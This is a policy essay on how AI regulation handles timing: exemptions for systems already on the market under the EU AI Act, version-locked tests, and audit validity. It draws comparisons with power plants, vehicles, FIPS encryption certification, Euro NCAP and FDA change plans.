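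| Version intended for city councils | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply from the start |
| Significant redesign in 2029 | Must comply in full | May need a new assessment |

Under Recital 39, a numbered paragraph in the amending regulation's preamble, if a maker has lawfully supplied one unit before the cut-off date, the exemption covers every other unit of the same type and model. The first maker can therefore keep selling its tool. If a thousand employers bought it in 2029, their applicants would lack the protection that the Act gives to people ranked by the second tool.

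One early customer could therefore save the maker a lot of money. If compliance would cost €400,000, the maker could give the first copy away and still save far more than it lost on the sale, because the Act's definition of supplying the market includes supply free of charge. The maker might not even need a customer, since "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system for its intended purpose. It could use the tool to rank its own job applicants.

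A company that had planned to launch in early 2028 therefore has a good reason to find a user by 1 December 2027, even if the tool isn't ready. But launching unfinished software to beat the date is risky, because any later repair might end the exemption.

The recital's language suits physical products such as X-ray machines better than online services. Hundreds of employers may log in to a single copy of a recruitment tool on the maker's servers, so it isn't clear what would count as a "unit". The exemption probably covers new customers too, since it depends on when the first unit reached the market.

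The scope of the 2030 deadline is also open to argument. The deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", and the Act generally determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider could describe its tool as being only for private employers. If a city council then bought the tool, the council and the provider might disagree about whether the deadline applied.

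### When an update ends the exemption

The amended article doesn't define a significant change in design. A recital in the original Act equates it in substance with a substantial modification, a test that depends on which changes the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment and on whether the system still complies. That test is hard to apply to exempt systems. They have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare an update with. They also haven't had to comply, so an authority would have to ask whether the update would have affected compliance if the rules had applied.

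Some updates are easy to classify. The exempt recruitment tool surely keeps its exemption if its maker moves a button, and almost certainly loses it if the maker adds a feature that scores applicants' facial expressions in video interviews. That feature may be illegal anyway.

Gradual changes are harder to assess. Suppose the maker retrains the tool every month on the latest applications. Each version ranks nearly everyone as the previous one did, but after two years the tool ranks half the applicants differently from the original. If authorities compare each version with the one before, the exemption might never end. They should compare each version with the one on the market at the cut-off date, because that is the one legislators chose to exempt. To do that they need a copy of the old version, but a maker exempt from the Act is also exempt from its record-keeping duties, so it may not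 have kept one.

Recital 39 leaves the status of minor changes unclear. It allows further sales while the design "remains unchanged", but requires full compliance only after a "significant change". The article mentions only significant changes, and a recital can't override an article, so a system with minor updates probably remains exempt.

Many recruitment tools run on a language model that the maker rents from another company. When that company withdraws the model, the maker has to switch to a newer one, and a new model that ranks applicants differently looks very much like a significant change in design. In effect, the developer of the underlying model decides when these tools lose their exemption, which may be well before 2030.

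The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models instead treat a model as the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main pre-training run, the long first stage of training. A developer could therefore take a model from June 2025, train it in 2026 to be much better at hacking, and still have until August 2027 to comply. The rule is easy for developers to apply, but it has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

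A dispute over Google's Gemini models shows how much can depend on the definition. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

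The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

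The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the change, because Deep Think is a mode that thinks for longer than a model in ordinary use. Google reported 45.1% for the first Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025. Even from that figure, the score nearly doubled in three months, which is hard to call anything but a material increase in performance. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure danger, but the promise covers any material increase, whether or not it is dangerous.

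Google's two replies are compatible if it ran the additional evaluations before the launch. In that case, it kept its promise to evaluate the update, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders couldn't see the results. Gallagher's inference about the new model is based mainly on timing, and the Midas Project is a critic of the companies it monitors. But Google's first answer would be weak even if Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. As the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, the same model can do far more under different settings, so testing it in its ordinary mode may miss what it can do with more time.

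Bucknall and colleagues proposed identification codes for each model version in outside evaluations. These would have shown which model Google was running, but not whether the old evaluation was still good enough. The EU code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models would have helped Google little here, since it depends on the new model scoring about the same as the old one.

### What an exemption saves and what it costs

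Adding a safeguard to a finished product usually costs more than building it in from the start. For this reason, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2008) argued in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that the best rule for new products can be wrong for existing ones.

Suppose a check for biased rankings costs the maker of a recruitment tool €400,000 during development or €1 million afterwards, and prevents €300,000 of harm to applicants each year. A new tool that will be used for five years should have the check, because spending €400,000 would prevent €1.5 million of harm. The maker of an old tool with two years left would spend €1 million to prevent €600,000 of harm, so it makes sense to exempt that tool.

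But if a replacement would have to comply, the exemption may lead the maker to keep the old tool for five more years instead of two. Applicants would then suffer €1.5 million of harm, and requiring the check would have been better. An exemption that expires after two years preserves the saving and removes the maker's reason to keep the old tool longer.

Louis Kaplow (1986), another legal economist, was more sceptical of relief for people affected by a change in the law. He argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that businesses already bear the risk of changes in prices or customers' tastes, and he saw little reason to treat legal risk differently. Relief works like insurance, so a company that expects to be exempt has less reason to prepare.

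In the example, a company designing a tool before the law is certain can add the check now for €400,000, or wait and risk having to add it later for €1 million. Without an exemption, adding it now is cheaper if the chance of a new law is above 40%. With an exemption, the company saves €400,000 by leaving the check out, however likely the law is, and the applicants bear the harm. The company also gains a cost advantage over any competitor that launches after the cut-off date.

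Kaplow's argument is strongest when companies can anticipate a rule. The AI Act's high-risk duties have been public since 2024, so a company that launches a tool in November 2027 can hardly claim to be surprised by them, although it can fairly complain if the technical standards are still missing. A company that launched in 2019 has a better claim to surprise, but Article 111 treats the two companies alike.

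### Old power plants, cars and trucks

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict federal limits for new power plants, but most existing plants were exempt until their owners modified them. Many were still running 40 years later. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) reported in *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* that units in operation by 1978 generated 45% of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010, but produced 75% of the sulphur dioxide and 64% of the nitrogen oxides from fossil-fuel plants. Per megawatt-hour, they emitted more than three and a half times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units.

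*Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2006) argued that stricter rules for new plants discourage companies from replacing old ones, which makes pollution control more expensive and can even increase pollution for a time. The evidence that pollution increases is mixed. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983 and found that the rules had slowed the replacement of old plants, but found no statistically significant increase in emissions. The 2010 figures can't show whether the rules increased pollution, because some old plants would have stayed open under any rule and polluted more than new ones.

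Owners and regulators argued for decades about what counted as a modification (Nash and Revesz, *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, 2007). Routine maintenance did not count. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that replacing a part with an equivalent one would be routine if it cost no more than 20% of what it would cost to replace the whole unit. Under that rule, an owner could have spent the price of a new unit in five stages without any of the work counting as a modification. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006. Retraining a recruitment tool every month raises the same difficulty, and authorities can't measure changes in a model as easily as they can add up repair bills.

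Research on cars gives a better estimate of how much of a rule's benefit can be lost when people delay replacement. Howard Gruenspecht (1982), in *Differentiated Regulation*, pointed out that stricter emission standards make new cars more expensive, so drivers keep their old, dirtier cars longer and total emissions could rise at first. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how the value of used cars affects how many of them owners scrap. They calculated that American fuel economy standards lose 13–16% of their expected fuel savings because old cars stay on the road longer, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the benefit intact.

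Buyers can also act before a rule starts. From 2007, the US cut the soot limit for new heavy trucks by 90%, but exempted trucks already sold. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, estimated that companies bought roughly 30,000 additional trucks in the months before the change, and found that sales slumped afterwards. The additional trucks could then be used for years under the old limits.

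### A certificate with a fixed end date

In September 2026 the US government retired FIPS 140-2, a security standard for cryptographic modules (the software or hardware that encrypts data), on a date it had announced years before. US federal agencies that need encryption must use modules that an accredited laboratory has tested and a joint US and Canadian programme has validated. According to the programme's web page, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, unvalidated encryption is equivalent to no encryption.

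According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the US Secretary of Commerce approved the successor, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. The programme began accepting modules under the new standard in September 2020 and stopped accepting new modules under the old one in April 2022. Companies therefore had seven and a half years to prepare, and could seek validation under the new standard for six of them. Few of the technical requirements had changed much.

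Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reports that the old certificates moved to "Historical" status on 21 September 2026, as scheduled. Agencies may keep Historical modules in existing systems but should not put them into new ones. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026) explains that agencies can also buy more of these modules for their existing systems. They have to stop using a module entirely only if its certificate is revoked.

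FIPS also has an open-ended exemption, but it is narrower than the AI Act's. An agency that builds a new system has to choose a module with a current certificate, whereas a new employer can buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that has never met the AI Act's requirements.

The long notice did not prevent a queue. Two months before the deadline, FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for the US government, counted 614 certifications under the new standard and 519 modules still waiting, of which 285 were under review and 234 were in laboratory testing. On 30 November, ten weeks after the deadline, 181 modules were still on NIST's *Modules In Process List*, including one that had been awaiting review since August 2025. If FedRAMP's 285 came from the same list, that queue had shrunk by more than a third. The validation programme had tried to speed up validation in 2024 by issuing interim validations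 that last two years instead of five.

*When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes how this affected OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In April 2025, OpenSSL added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, but the validated version didn't get its certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their own products then had to test and release new versions before their customers could benefit. By December, only 23 of the 854 records under the new standard covered either of the two main quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule was meant to guarantee good encryption, but it had kept some regulated users from newer protection that was already standard in web browsers.

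Several agencies relaxed the deadline for those still waiting on certification. FedRAMP let cloud providers switch to a certified module, keep their Historical one, or adopt a new module before it was certified. Providers that chose either of the last two had to record it as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP refused to recommend any of the three options, and adopting a module before certification is hard to reconcile with NIST's view that unvalidated encryption provides no protection.

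The U.S. Election Assistance Commission requires the cryptographic modules in voting machines to have a current certificate on the day it certifies the machine, so a module's certificate could expire while the machine was still being tested. Replacing a module at that stage is slow and expensive, and nobody could renew a certificate under the old standard. The commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) therefore allows Historical modules, whose certificates are no longer current, case by case and only in machines submitted before 1 January 2027. The manufacturer must give its reasons, describe the alternatives it considered and show that the encryption still meets current guidance.

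The Pentagon suspended one of the main checks on defence contractors' compliance before the deadline. Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, had warned that Historical certificates would weaken contractors' evidence in audits. A Pentagon programme called CMMC was due to make assessments by outside firms compulsory for many contractors on 10 November. In July the Pentagon suspended that step, according to Alspach (2026) in *CMMC*, and an order from its chief information officer told officials to remove the assessments from contracts and calls for bids. Contractors still have to protect the data and can still be required to assess themselves. The Pentagon's stated concern was the cost and complexity for small contractors, so the FIPS queue was probably not the reason.

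The date was probably kept because it required so little of existing systems. If agencies had been forced to switch off every old module on 21 September, there would have been much more pressure to postpone, as there was with Europe's high-risk rules.

### Products that last months

Delayed replacement is a smaller danger with frontier models than it was with power plants, which run for decades. A leading AI model can lose its place within months, as the ARC-AGI-3 records showed, and a developer that kept an exempt model instead of replacing it would soon lose its customers. By August 2027, few people will probably still use general-purpose models from before August 2025, so the deadline will matter to few developers.

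High-risk systems can last much longer. A hospital may keep a scanner for ten years, and an employer has little reason to replace a recruitment tool that seems to work. If the tool's maker runs it on downloaded model weights, the model's developer cannot force a change by withdrawing the model. The only open-ended exemption in Article 111 therefore covers some of the systems most likely to stay in use.

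Software companies can also beat the cut-off date more easily than truck makers could. Before the 2007 limits, truck makers had to build and sell each additional truck. Under recital 39, a software company needs only one user before the date and can then supply copies of the same design for years. A rush of launches in November 2027 would suggest that companies are doing this.

An exemption that ends when a system is redesigned can also discourage repairs. Suppose the maker of an exempt recruitment tool discovers that the tool ranks women too low. If the repair counts as a significant change in design, the maker has to meet every high-risk requirement at once, so it may leave the fault alone. Legislators could let makers carry out documented safety repairs without losing the exemption. The exemption would then need an end date, because otherwise a maker could keep an old design on sale forever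 through a series of repairs.

An end date works only if enough people are available to assess the replacements. Recruitment tools will probably avoid a queue like the one for FIPS, because biometric systems are currently the only listed use for which the Act provides outside assessment bodies. Medical devices and other regulated products may need assessment by such a body. If that took 19 months, as OpenSSL's validation did, the AI model inside a device could be several generations old before a hospital could buy it. Authorities could at least judge each product by the date its maker applied, much as the Election Assistance Commission did for voting machines, so that makers who apply on time aren't penalized for the assessors' delays.

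## Combining stable rules with changing tests

A regulator can keep its rules fixed for years and still change the test questions every month. It does this through layered locking, which gives each part of a requirement its own notice period and revision date.

For a rule on chemical weapons, the regulator could publish the duty, the kinds of dangerous help it will test for, and the pass mark, and keep all three unchanged for two years. The evaluator would write new secret questions for each round of testing.

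Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, introduced something similar in January 2026 for crash-prevention systems such as automatic braking. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe how it tests a car's response when the car in front brakes. This test used to have four versions, all with the same speeds and point of impact. The published ranges now include 11 combinations of speeds and seven points of impact.

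Carmakers predict how their car will perform, and Euro NCAP checks the predictions with randomly selected tests. For each scenario, it also picks a small variation at random, such as a target that moves at a slightly different speed. A car that does worse than predicted gets no credit for that variation. About 80% of the score comes from the standard range of conditions, 10% from harder published conditions, and the last 10% from variations like these and the carmaker's own evidence about conditions such as rain and glare.

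Euro NCAP made the change after trying such variations. Some cars that did well in the standard tests reacted much worse when testers placed traffic cones beside the road or partly hid a pedestrian. Palao and colleagues published detailed results for only four cars, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

An AI evaluator could similarly publish the languages, disguises and conversation lengths it may use, then test random combinations of them. The published ranges would help small developers, who lack the resources to prepare for everything. The evaluator would have more work, since it would need enough questions for each range to keep the result from depending on luck.

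### Can a secret test lead to a fine?

Euro NCAP can surprise carmakers without much legal difficulty because its ratings are voluntary. A regulator that fines a company or blocks a product has to meet a higher standard.

United States law already requires a form of version locking for penalties. Under the principle of fair notice, the government cannot punish people under a rule they could not reasonably have understood beforehand. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court cancelled a $25,000 fine that the Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on General Electric over its handling of toxic chemicals. The court accepted the agency's interpretation of its own rules, but found that the rules had not given the company fair warning of that interpretation. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with broadcasters whose programmes had aired before the Federal Communications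 Commission tightened its policy on indecency.

The corresponding EU principle is legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable. In 2005, security staff ordered Gottfried Heinrich off a plane in Vienna because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU's list of prohibited articles was in an unpublished annex. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals.

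Heinrich needed to know what he could not bring, but the ruling did not require airports to announce which bags they would search or how. By the same reasoning, a company can fairly be fined after failing an undisclosed test if the test is only evidence that it broke a published duty. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a nerve agent, for example, it doesn't matter that the developer had never seen the question. But a score of 68 on a benchmark whose subject and pass mark were both secret would be a poor basis for a fine.

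Borderline questions, such as which pesticides work in the same way as nerve agents, are harder because a developer may not know that the evaluator considers the answer dangerous. The regulator could leave out questions on which independent experts disagree. It could also follow the approach in the General Electric case, ordering the developer to fix the model but fining the developer only if the problem recurs after the regulator has explained its interpretation.

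General wording can be fair, and European courts accept it if a company can foresee the consequences, with legal advice if necessary. They could probably uphold the EU code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluation on that basis, but a fine for not using a method published the week before would be hard to defend.

The company also needs a way to contest the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits in which companies could correct factual errors in draft findings and take unresolved disputes to arbitration. They also want companies to promise not to look at or keep the test questions without the auditor's consent. These proposals conflict when a company disputes a particular question, because it would struggle to challenge a question it hasn't seen.

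One solution is for the evaluator to reveal only the questions on which the penalty depends and then retire them. If a model fails 30 of 1,000 hidden questions, the evaluator loses 3% of its hidden questions. A neutral expert could review the questions first, which would also help small developers that can't afford a long dispute.

### How old can a locked test become?

In an invented example, a regulator publishes a new version of its test every 12 months and gives six months' notice before each version applies. Developers are judged by the version that applies when they start training, and they release their models nine months later.

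The regulator publishes version 1 in month 0, and it applies from month 6. Version 2 comes out in month 12 and applies from month 18. A developer that starts training just before month 18 is still judged by version 1, which is already almost 18 months old. When it releases the model in month 27, so is the test. With N as the notice period, U as the interval between versions and P as the time from lock to release:

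oldest content at release = N + U + P = 6 + 12 + 9 = 27 months

A developer that starts training in month 6 is judged by the same version of the test, which is only 15 months old when the developer releases its model. The table shows how the test's maximum age changes with each term.

| | Notice (N) | Interval (U) | Lock to release (P) | Oldest content at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock at start of training | 6 | 12 | 9 | 27 months |
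| Same, with shorter notice | 3 | 12 | 9 | 24 months |
| Same, with more frequent versions | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 months |
| Lock at submission for testing | 6 | 12 | 1 | 19 months |
| Lock at release | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 months |

Shorter notice and later locking burden developers, and more frequent versions create more work for evaluators. Locking at submission instead of at the start of training makes the oldest content eight months newer. Locking at release gains only one more month, and the rules could change while the evaluator is still testing the model.

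A developer whose version locks at submission risks having to meet a version published after training began. It trains for eight months before submitting, so a version published in the first two months of training will apply by the time it submits. With one new version a year, the chance of this is about one in six. The regulator could remove the risk by giving eight months' notice, because the developer would then know on the first day of training which version it would face, provided it submitted on time. The oldest content would be 8 + 12 + 1 = 21 months old, six months newer than with a lock at the start of training. Compared with that lock, the developer would lose only the guarantee of six months' notice before training begins.

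Test questions of any of these ages would be too old, because models went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months. Layered locking lets the regulator choose different terms for each part.

| | Notice (N) | Interval (U) | Lock to release (P) | Oldest content at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and risk categories | 12 | 24 | 9 | 45 months |
| Pass marks and testing rules | 6 | 12 | 1 | 19 months |
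| Secret questions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 months |

The formula counts from publication, so the ideas behind a test are older still. Euro NCAP spent three years developing its new crash-avoidance tests.

Evaluators also need time to use new questions properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, short of the EU code's 20 business days. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. An evaluator with a week will probably use tests it already has, which are the ones developers are most likely to know. During a longer access period, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the version it releases.

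### Ratings with a date

Euro NCAP revises its tests on a fixed schedule. All protocols stay unchanged during each three-year rating period, and Euro NCAP announced well in advance that new periods would begin in 2026, 2029 and 2032. It publishes the details later. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025), which covers tests such as the braking scenario, is dated March 2025, about nine months before it took effect.

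Documents can change even within a fixed period. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) reached version 1.2 in July 2026, half a year into the current period. Euro NCAP reserves the right to correct errors, and carmakers can at least see from the version number that they need to check for changes.

Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a car's rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which it is issued and for the next two periods. Ratings issued in January 2026 and December 2028 both expire at the end of 2034, so the first lasts nearly nine years and the second six. By that date, the March 2025 protocol will be almost ten years old. AI ratings would need much shorter periods. With six-month periods, a rating would last 12 to 18 months under the same rule.

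Euro NCAP can also suspend a rating early if the carmaker doesn't confirm each year that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes still meet its criteria. A carmaker that wants to keep a rating after a redesign should contact Euro NCAP about four months before the new version goes on sale. Otherwise, Euro NCAP may assume that the redesigned car no longer meets the requirements. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows what has changed. The same approach would make sense for AI models that developers update without a new name.

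The tested car has to match the one customers buy. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), test cars come from normal production, and Euro NCAP publishes their software version. If testers find prototype parts, they repeat the test, and the carmaker faces stricter selection rules for its next two models.

A carmaker, a Euro NCAP member or another organisation can nominate a car, and whoever nominates it pays for its tests. A similar arrangement would let a public body pay for testing a small AI developer's model. Laboratories can plan their equipment around the three-year cycle. Because they depend on carmakers for some of their income, Euro NCAP doesn't let the same laboratory test one make more than three times in a row.

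### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get certain future changes approved together with the product, under a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

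Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. If a significant change isn't in the plan or doesn't meet its criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation. FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific, verifiable changes, so a manufacturer couldn't simply reserve the right to improve its model. The guidance that FDA reissued in August 2025 keeps this arrangement (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

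Fibresolve, a program that checks lung scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, has used such a plan. Version 1 used only the scans, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan had specified in advance that version 2 could be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1.

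Version 2 detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, compared with 34 for version 1. It correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the detection rate was −1.2 to +9.1 points, well above the −10 limit, so the update passed. The study doesn't show that version 2 is better, however. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve, but they could not change the limit after seeing the results.

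Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but if the company later tests five more versions on these 300 patients and keeps whichever does best, it may end up with a program that suits those patients particularly well. A regulator could require some new, hidden cases for each update and keep the old ones for comparison.

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 had a change plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. FDA didn't finalise its guidance until that December, so the share may have risen since. Small manufacturers pay for the planning upfront and benefit only if they make the changes, though they can ask FDA for feedback on a draft. The plans leave FDA with fewer applications to review, but it has to judge changes before manufacturers make them.

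The method would suit a recruitment tool that its maker retrains every month. It would work less well for a new frontier model, because the developer can't list all the abilities that further training will produce. The developer could still get smaller changes approved in advance, such as updates to a filter.

### When an audit stops being valid

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the change. Certificates could also expire on a fixed date.

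Certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, already combine the two approaches. They normally last three years, but auditors return at least once a year and can withdraw a certificate early. A similar schedule might suit an AI company's management, but its models change much faster. Brundage and colleagues propose checking slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the models' behaviour continuously.

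A certificate with a fixed end date is easy to plan for, but it can be out of date long before it expires. One that expires after a material change is more accurate but less predictable, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should count as material. A regulator could have certificates expire at whichever comes first and limit the new review to what has changed. If a developer replaces one filter, for example, the auditor would test the new filter but not interview the whole security team again.

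Frequent audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If a company needed a new basic audit every six months, it would spend $600,000 to $1.2 million a year. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a start-up with ten employees probably couldn't. Auditors would also need enough staff for the repeat work, or companies' certificates would expire while they waited, as happened with encryption modules.

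The proposal spares many small developers because it covers only frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The threshold therefore moves as the state of the art advances. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader recommendation, that policymakers should be able to change a threshold's value and also replace the measure behind it. The EU code's drafters asked for similar flexibility with the AI Act's compute threshold.

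A threshold that moves with the state of the art makes it harder for a developer to know whether it will be covered, because coverage depends partly on its competitors. Such a threshold can also exempt a dangerous model merely because better ones have appeared. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent is just as dangerous after it falls a year behind. Regulators could use the moving threshold for expensive audits and keep fixed limits for particular dangers.

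### Urgent changes

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines had inspected them. The risk was too urgent to give the airlines six months' notice.

An AI regulator might face a similar emergency if someone published a prompt that got past most companies' filters against requests for help making nerve agents. The regulator would need the power to require a new test and a fix immediately. US agencies can already skip the usual public comment on a rule when they have "good cause", for example because a delay would harm the public.

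Such a power could undermine every other promise of notice if regulators used it routinely. The law could require them to publish their evidence, limit the change to the new danger and let that change expire after 90 days unless they adopted it through the normal procedure. Regulators should not fine developers for failing a new test they did not yet know about, but could require them to restrict a model until they had fixed it.

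Small developers may have nobody available to rebuild a filter over a weekend. The regulator could let them block the whole subject temporarily, even if this also blocked some harmless questions. Evaluators would have to write the test in a hurry and would probably make more mistakes, which is another reason to use the first results for repairs instead of fines.

### Safeguards for the next model

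Rules that apply only when a company releases a model don't cover how the company uses it before then. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Anthropic's late change to its security standard, thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from companies' internal use of their models. He also expects requirements tied to a release to produce poor work, because companies rush to launch and press staff to finish whatever is delaying the release.

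He would prefer transparency rules that require reports quarterly or within a set time after a release. These reports should sometimes cover models that a company uses only internally, particularly if they are far more capable than its public ones. He doesn't want to require a report before every internal use, at least unless progress becomes much faster, because that would make the rush worse and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to include internal use.

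A quarterly report may arrive too late, after a dangerous model has been released. Greenblatt accepts that companies reporting quarterly would be relying on tests of an earlier model as evidence about a later one. He considers this reasonable if progress is slow and continuous enough and the safeguards include a buffer. The safeguards should be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six.

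Suppose a company reports every three months and takes one month to prepare each report. Just before a new report comes out, the latest published evidence is four months old. Safeguards with a six-month buffer leave two months to spare. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the same buffer lasts only three months, and the company is unprotected for the last month before each report. It then needs stronger safeguards or more frequent reports.

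A buffer requires developers to pay for protection before they need it, which is hardest for small developers. Those well behind the frontier can at least learn from what happened when larger companies' models reached the same level. Evaluators also have to judge whether a safeguard would stop a model more capable than any they can test. They can get some idea by having human experts attack the safeguard, or by giving the current model more tools and time than users can give it, but neither method shows exactly what the next model will do.
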